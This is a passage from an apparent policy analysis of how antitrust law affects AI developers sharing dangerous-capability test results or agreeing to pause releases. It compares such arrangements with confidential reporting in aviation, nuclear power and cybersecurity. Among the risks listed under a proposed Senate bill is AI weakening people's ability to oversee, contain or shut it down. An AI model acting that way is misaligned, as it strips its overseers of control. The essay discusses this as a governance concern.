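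Developers also cannot count on safety as a defence, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more sympathetic to pauses that follow a failed evaluation, since the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, action by state prosecutors and damages of three times the actual loss.

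An arrangement that rationed releases after every model had tested clear would be the most exposed to antitrust challenge, though the details could matter. In Aumann's game, the private draw with equal odds leads to an average of 2/3 of a launch, the same as when the developers act independently, and raises their payoffs only by preventing simultaneous launches. The draw that favours "both wait" raises their payoffs further but reduces the average to 1/2. A pooling body that chose the second draw would be restricting output to raise its members' profits.

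Developers used to have some general guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for federal antitrust enforcement. The agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors included "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy statements and didn't reflect how the law had developed (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented. From February 23 to April 24, 2026, the agencies invited comments on possible new guidance (Abbott 2026, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*).

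Two other legal routes offer partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. It could cover joint testing, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states how the department views a proposed arrangement. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that these reviews often take months, which is too slow for researchers who have just found an urgent problem. The delay matters less for a pooling body, which could submit its rule once, before it opened. The letter still wouldn't protect the body's members from private lawsuits or claims under state law.

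### What developers say the law has stopped them doing

In written testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under existing antitrust and export-control law (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Just Security also quotes him on distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. He said Forum members had to be "fairly conservative" even about discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter ...".

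This suggests that the law has restrained joint action, but it is weaker evidence that the law has restrained the sharing of test results. The Forum's agreement has covered dangerous capabilities since March 2025, so its members' lawyers were evidently willing to allow some sharing on that subject.

Just Security reports that staff at some leading developers, speaking off the record, often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not collaborating more. In-house lawyers can't easily give researchers general permission to contact their counterparts at other companies, because whether such contact is legal depends heavily on the facts of each case. The writers' institute advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject and supports it, so they have a stake in the matter. They acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep companies from collaborating.

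Outsiders have difficulty telling these explanations apart. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation exercise that covered only publicly released models. Felstead suggests they may have feared that including unreleased models would draw regulators' scrutiny. But neither company would want to show its main competitor an unreleased model even if the law clearly allowed it. When Anthropic redacted METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research, it cited competition, not antitrust law, as the reason.

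Some lawyers think developers already have more freedom than they claim. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing routes offer varying degrees of protection and oversight for joint safety work. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a "ruse".

The antitrust experts who contributed anonymously to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but favoured guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies should weigh lost competition against safety at all, because they lack the expertise and the Professional Engineers decision arguably forbids it. At least one was open to an exemption, arguing that explicit coordination without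 an exemption or guidance would be a slippery slope.

If sharing results is already mostly lawful, guidance might be enough for a body that only exchanged them. Guidance would be much less reassuring for a body that told developers to wait, because private plaintiffs could still argue that the arrangement was illegal per se.

### The bill introduced in July 2026

Congress has dealt with a similar fear before, over sharing information about cyberattacks. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC found that antitrust advice had made some companies reluctant to share this information. They said that antitrust law was not, and should not be, a roadblock to legitimate sharing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then declared that private companies don't violate antitrust law by exchanging certain information about cyber threats, or by helping each other with them, for cybersecurity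 purposes. According to Just Security, the exemption may not have changed much about what was legal but made the law far clearer. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the exemption already covers some sharing among AI developers, but recommends an explicit provision.

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill modelled on that exemption, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. It applies to six kinds of risk from AI:

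1. A hostile state steals, copies or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or causes operators to lose control of it, with serious consequences.
4. AI substantially weakens people's ability to oversee, contain or shut it down.
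5. AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the first four.
6. AI is open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits a hostile state.

Companies could exchange information about these risks in good faith if they did so "exclusively" to address those risks, meaning that any other purpose was insubstantial. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce the risks, as long as they first sent the Justice Department written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They wouldn't need to wait for approval.

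A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to show that it had more likely than not acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction if the company failed to show this, or if the arrangement was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. For example, the government might argue that a delay among careful developers would let a reckless one take the lead.

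The bill would protect some parts of a mediator better than others.

| Part of the mediator | Would the bill protect it? |
|---|---|
| Reporting an alarm in good faith | Yes, if the danger is on the list |
| Reporting a clear result | Probably, because it helps others evaluate a listed risk |
| Advising developers to wait after an alarm | Yes, if the Justice Department gets notice first |
| Advising developers that they can ship | Uncertain, because they would use the information commercially |
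| Rationing releases after every model has tested clear | Probably not, unless the releases themselves create a listed risk |
| Excluding a member that lies | Uncertain, because the provision on exchanges doesn't permit boycotts |

The protected parties must be "non-Federal entities", which would include a private pooling body but not a federal agency acting as one.

The uncertainty about advice to ship is serious because the mediator uses that advice to reward honesty. A company that receives information loses the exemption unless it uses the information for a listed security purpose, and it must have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. When A ships on the mediator's advice, it makes money from B's result. A could argue that it used B's result to evaluate its own model and that the launch followed from the evaluation, but a court might decide that the launch was the purpose.

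The notice could also weaken the incentive to be honest, depending on who writes it. If both developers had to sign a notice that listed every alarm, a developer that sent a false alarm would learn its rival's result and benefit from the lie, as in an open exchange. To prevent this, the pooling body could file the notice on its members' behalf without showing it to them. The bill requires the companies to submit the notice and doesn't specify whether an intermediary may do so for them. It keeps the notice out of public records and lets the government use it only to decide on an injunction.

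The bill could deter false alarms. A developer that lied to make its rival wait wouldn't have acted in good faith, so it couldn't use the exemption if customers or the deceived rival sued. The threat of a lawsuit would then discourage lying, as the penalty after an audit would.

Concealed alarms are different because antitrust law doesn't generally require a company to tell its competitors what it has found. The bill also protects developers only from antitrust claims, so a developer that withholds alarms for fear of other lawsuits would still have reason to withhold them.

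The exemption may pass as part of the annual defence policy bill instead of as a separate law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow version in the bill earlier in the year. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking its experts whether AI companies needed an exemption, which suggests that Congress hadn't enacted one by then. Congress usually passes the defence bill in December, so the exemption could become law soon if it is in the final text.

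### Moats, smaller developers and open models

The sponsors present the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. Their announcement, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), concentrates on theft, distillation and sharing information about threats, and doesn't mention agreements to delay a release. The bill's supporters include Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, says that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". If companies still shared little after such a law passed, that would suggest antitrust law had not been the main obstacle.

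The administration has been much less welcoming to the broader exemption that AI companies have sought for a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies have approached both Congress and federal regulators. In business jargon, a moat is anything that protects an established company from new competitors. Ferguson, the FTC's chair, made a similar accusation in September, a week after Amodei called for permission to coordinate. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes Ferguson as saying that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

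Officials had already made clear that they value rivalry among AI developers. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes a White House economic adviser calling it a blessing that at least five leading developers keep overtaking one another. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief wanted a strong American industry but warned companies about improper information-sharing and collaboration.

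A post written from Anthropic's point of view and reproduced by The Code/X Archive replies that the company tries to propose measures that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would restrict only the very best models.

This answers part of the charge, but it creates a problem for a pooling body. A smaller developer with a model similar to the ones its rivals were holding back could release it and gain the market advantage. The public would still face the danger, and the leaders would have less reason to wait. Applying the body's rule to any model above a certain capability, regardless of the company's size, would avoid this but would burden smaller developers more. The bill doesn't distinguish by size. Just Security points out that the bill would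 protect startups, which don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum and can least afford long legal reviews.

Developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run and modify a model, have a particular reason to worry about shared pauses. A company that keeps its weights private can respond to an alarm by adding filters and monitoring customers' use, then release the model. Those external safeguards don't constrain a downloaded model, and Just Security notes that users can also cheaply train away its built-in refusals. If a pooling body told everyone to wait until they had adequate safeguards, its closed members might wait for weeks and its open members indefinitely. The danger could justify that difference, but the delay would also remove a cheaper competitor, and the closed developers would then have trouble proving that they had supported it only for safety.

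## What confidential reporting in other industries shows

Aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity all have bodies that collect unfavourable information in confidence from companies or their staff. None of these bodies tells competitors when to release a product, so their records aren't a direct test of the rule for developers A and B. They give some idea, though, of when people will report bad news about themselves.

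### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says that airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. Nothing in this account suggests that the airline wanted to withhold the warning from its competitors.

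The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to set up a confidential reporting system. Because the FAA punishes pilots who break its rules, it asked NASA, which has no such power, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA agreed to fund the system, which opened in April 1976. Reporting is voluntary. A NASA analyst removes anything that could identify the reporter, and NASA then publishes the lessons and sends alerts to organisations that can fix the hazard.

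Pilots also get some protection in return. According to GAJSC (2026), a newsletter for private pilots, nobody can use a report in disciplinary action, with some exceptions, mainly accidents and crimes. The FAA also usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, even if the FAA learns of it some other way. In the running example's terms, the waiver can make the cost of reporting, *c*, negative, so a pilot may be better off reporting even without caring what happens to anyone else.

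NASA generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. February 2026 was a quieter month, with 8,846 reports, of which 4,695 came from airline and air-taxi pilots, 266 from air traffic controllers and 260 from mechanics. NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

These numbers show that many people will report to a third party, but not what share of incidents they report. When reports to a separate programme for charter and business flights fell in 2025, the foundation that runs it suggested several explanations, including better safety. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reports that the foundation also warned that staff might have been taking part less. The foundation's own review, ACSF (2026), says that crews are more willing to disclose errors when they can't be punished for it, but that the data can't yet show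 how much the risk has changed.

Staff may stop reporting if they doubt that they will be protected. The Aviation Safety Action Program lets airline employees report violations without fear of reprisal. AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program* says that American Airlines and Delta had both withdrawn at one point over concerns that pilots were being punished despite coming forward. A government audit also found that some employees mistook the programme for a general amnesty.

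Most people who report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) are individuals, and they don't need their employer's agreement. An equivalent for AI would take reports from the people who run dangerous-capability evaluations, and might reveal alarming results that their company had concealed. Hiding the reporter's identity would be much harder, though, because a company could probably list everyone who had seen a particular result.

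### Airlines that pool flight data

Airlines also share information as companies. In 2007, the FAA launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which combines airlines' flight data with other safety records. MITRE, a non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, acts as a "trusted intermediary" between the airlines and the FAA, according to the article *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)*. An airline can compare its rate of ground-proximity or collision warnings with the rate for all participants.

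MITRE's role is close to that of a mediator. It receives private data from competing airlines and gives each of them something useful that it couldn't work out alone. MITRE doesn't tell airlines what to do, but one with an unusually high rate of warnings has an obvious reason to find out why.

ASIAS had data from 41 airlines by September 2020, according to an audit by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG, 2021). The FAA said these airlines represented 99% of air carrier operations. Business jet operators also began joining, and Rosenkrans (2015), in *Peripheral Vision*, writes that they were attracted by a proven safety programme that cost them little and kept their data secure.

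Flight data is also harder to distort than a written report. Aircraft record routine flights as well as alarming ones, so an airline that wanted to look safer would have to withhold or alter recordings, whereas a developer can leave an alarming result out of its report.

The secrecy that reassures airlines also limits what the FAA's own inspectors can see. In an earlier audit, the inspector general found that most inspectors and analysts didn't use ASIAS, and warned that inspectors "may be missing important safety information" about the airlines they oversaw (quoted in The Washington Times, 2013). DOT OIG found in 2021 that inspectors still had no access to national trends, 14 years after the programme began. The FAA also lacked a robust way of deciding which requests for analysis to handle first. A pooling body that promised similar secrecy might leave government inspectors unaware of an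 alarm at a company they were inspecting.

### Nuclear plants that pay for one another's accidents

In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Other nuclear operators quickly founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. INPO grades each plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and keeps the grades from the public.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says operators supported INPO because they recognised that any one operator's actions affected all of them. The Price-Anderson Act writes part of this shared risk into law by requiring the owners of every reactor to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the official regulator, calls this a "suicide pact" and says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible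 to get insurance. If that is right, operators have little real choice about joining, although membership is formally voluntary.

INPO has little formal power over its members, so it relies on peer pressure. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes a private but highly critical review, after which chief executives must attend a meeting about the results. Michael Morris, who then chaired American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at the company's two reactors in Michigan, but knew less about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio. His comment is only an anecdote, but it compares plants under the same management.

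INPO can also take its concerns to an executive's superiors. In 1987, the regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the plant's owner a damning letter, and the owner's chief executive and president left soon afterwards.

In the running example, this shared risk is *h*, the loss from a rival's mistake. If reporting an alarm reduces a developer's payoff by 0.5, the developer will report only if *h* is at least 1. That threshold rises to 2.5 if the two developers' results agree 80% of the time. Lawmakers could raise *h* by making AI developers contribute to the damages from one another's accidents. But if this only shifted some of the damages from the developer at fault to its rivals, it would also make reckless releases cheaper.

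Even a large shared risk doesn't guarantee candour. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO's reviews had not uncovered the problem. The operator later paid $28 million and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the regulator about earlier inspections. The employees had been trying to keep the plant running past the date by which the regulator wanted it inspected. Shutting down would have meant losing money immediately to prevent an accident that might never have happened.

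INPO's success also comes only partly from voluntary reporting, because its inspectors visit the plants themselves. It resembles Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor more than a mediator that waits for reports. Its members can discuss a bad grade in front of one another because a competitor gains very little from hearing it. In a similar meeting, AI executives would learn which rival had found a dangerous capability. To use peer pressure, a pooling body would have to hold the meeting after all the developers had settled their release plans.

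### A threat feed with few contributors

Companies that defend computer networks can help one another by sharing signs of an attack, such as the internet address it came from. Several industries have centres for this. Banks and other financial firms own one. Another, for electricity companies, manages a programme that uses devices at the edges of utilities' networks to gather data. IC OIG (2019), a joint report by several US inspectors general, says the participating utilities served about 75% of US electricity customers.

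In 2016, the US Department of Homeland Security launched a broader system, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which passes these signs, called indicators, between computers in near real time. It is free to join and hides contributors' identities. The 2015 law behind it gives companies legal protection for sharing such information, including the antitrust exemption that later inspired the Schiff–Banks bill.

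AIS offered secrecy, legal protection and a low price, and organisations signed up, but almost none of them contributed. *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), by the department's inspector general (DHS OIG), found that only 2 of 188 participants shared any indicators in 2017, and only 9 of 252 in 2018. The next table uses figures from a later DHS OIG audit, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

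| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The swings in volume come mostly from individual contributors. The Record reports that sharing fell 93% between 2020 and 2022 largely because one federal agency stopped contributing over "unspecified security concerns". The recovery in 2024 came from a single cybersecurity company, which supplied 89% of the indicators in the public feed and 83% of those in the federal one. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. (The total probably also counts many indicators twice, because the company added more than 4 million to each feed.)

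Participants had mixed opinions of what they received. In the 2020 audit, DHS OIG asked 17 of them, and 11 said the indicators lacked the context they needed to decide what to do. Five called the programme effective or helpful. Two years later, DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reported that most indicators still lacked context, and that auditors couldn't confirm the claimed growth in the number of indicators. For the 2025 audit, DHS OIG approached 135 participants and heard back from 10. Those it interviewed found AIS useful, but participants who respond may well be the programme's keenest users.

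One explanation for the shortage of contributors to AIS is that participants receive the feed whether or not they contribute. Like a developer whose evaluation raised an alarm, they gain nothing from contributing that would make up for even a little effort. Contributing takes staff time, and officials told auditors that some federal bodies were reluctant to spend it. Others said they had nothing unique to offer, which is a more innocent reason and wouldn't apply to the developer.

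Legal protection may have mattered less than its supporters expected. The 2015 law lapsed in autumn 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, the current one ending on December 11, 2026. Michael Daniel runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The lapse was a weak test, because it was brief and companies may have expected Congress to restore the protection. Industry groups still want the law and have asked Congress to extend it to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

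The audits also show that membership figures can be misleading. Between 2016 and 2018, participation in AIS more than doubled while the number of contributors stayed in single digits. The Frontier Model Forum's upbeat account of its first year calls for the same caution because it includes no count of reports.

### Why AI developers are a harder case

The four systems meet different conditions of the theory, and AI developers would have trouble with most of them.

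| System | Shared harm from an accident | Cost of reporting | Evidence | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Crews use the same airspace and procedures | Often negative, because of the waiver | Mostly the reporter's word | NASA removes identifying details |
| ASIAS | Airlines face many of the same hazards | Low | Automatic recordings | MITRE keeps airlines' data from the regulator |
| INPO | Very large, and partly set by law | Low compared with losing insurance | Inspectors visit the plant | The public doesn't see the grades, but peers discuss them |
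| AIS | One attacker can hit many participants | Low, but with no reward for contributing | Participants can check indicators, but many lack context | The feed hides contributors' names |
| Pooling body for AI developers | Uncertain | Possibly high, because of lawsuits and rivals' reactions | Good for many alarms, poor for clear results | Difficult with so few developers |

There are so few leading AI developers that removing names would do little to hide who reported a result. A pilot's report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System is one of thousands that month. If a pooling body with six members announced that one of them had found a dangerous capability, each of the others would have at most five suspects, and could rule out any that had no comparable model. Publishing averages has the same problem. An airline that subtracts its own data from the average for 41 airlines learns almost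 nothing about any one competitor, but if an average covered only two developers, each could work out the other's figure exactly. The body would have to give advice privately instead of publishing anonymous results.

An alarm also reveals much more about a company's commercial position than a near miss does. A report that a pilot misread a chart doesn't help a competitor build a better aircraft. Aircraft makers are a closer match for AI developers, since Boeing has one main rival, Airbus, and knows about its own designs before anyone else flies them. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about a new flight-control system on the 737 MAX, which later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Full disclosure could have led the FAA to require more pilot training, making the aircraft less attractive to airlines. The case shows employees hiding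 a product's behaviour when disclosure threatened sales, even in an industry known for its reporting culture. However, they hid it from a regulator, so the case doesn't show that a confidential pooling body would have failed.

The third difference is that most of these systems collect reports of events that have already happened. A near miss may be recorded on radar and seen by a second crew, and a network attack leaves traces in the logs. Someone else may therefore report the event first, so staying silent is risky. A dangerous capability can exist in an unreleased model without causing any event, and if the developer never tests for it, there is no evidence for others to find.

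ASRS and AIS also need only reports of problems, whereas the rule for A and B needs every clear result as well as every alarm. ASIAS comes closest to collecting both, because aircraft record uneventful flights too. A pooling body could copy this by having developers' systems automatically log every evaluation they run and send the results to the body. It would then no longer rely on developers to decide to report, though it would still depend on what they chose to test.
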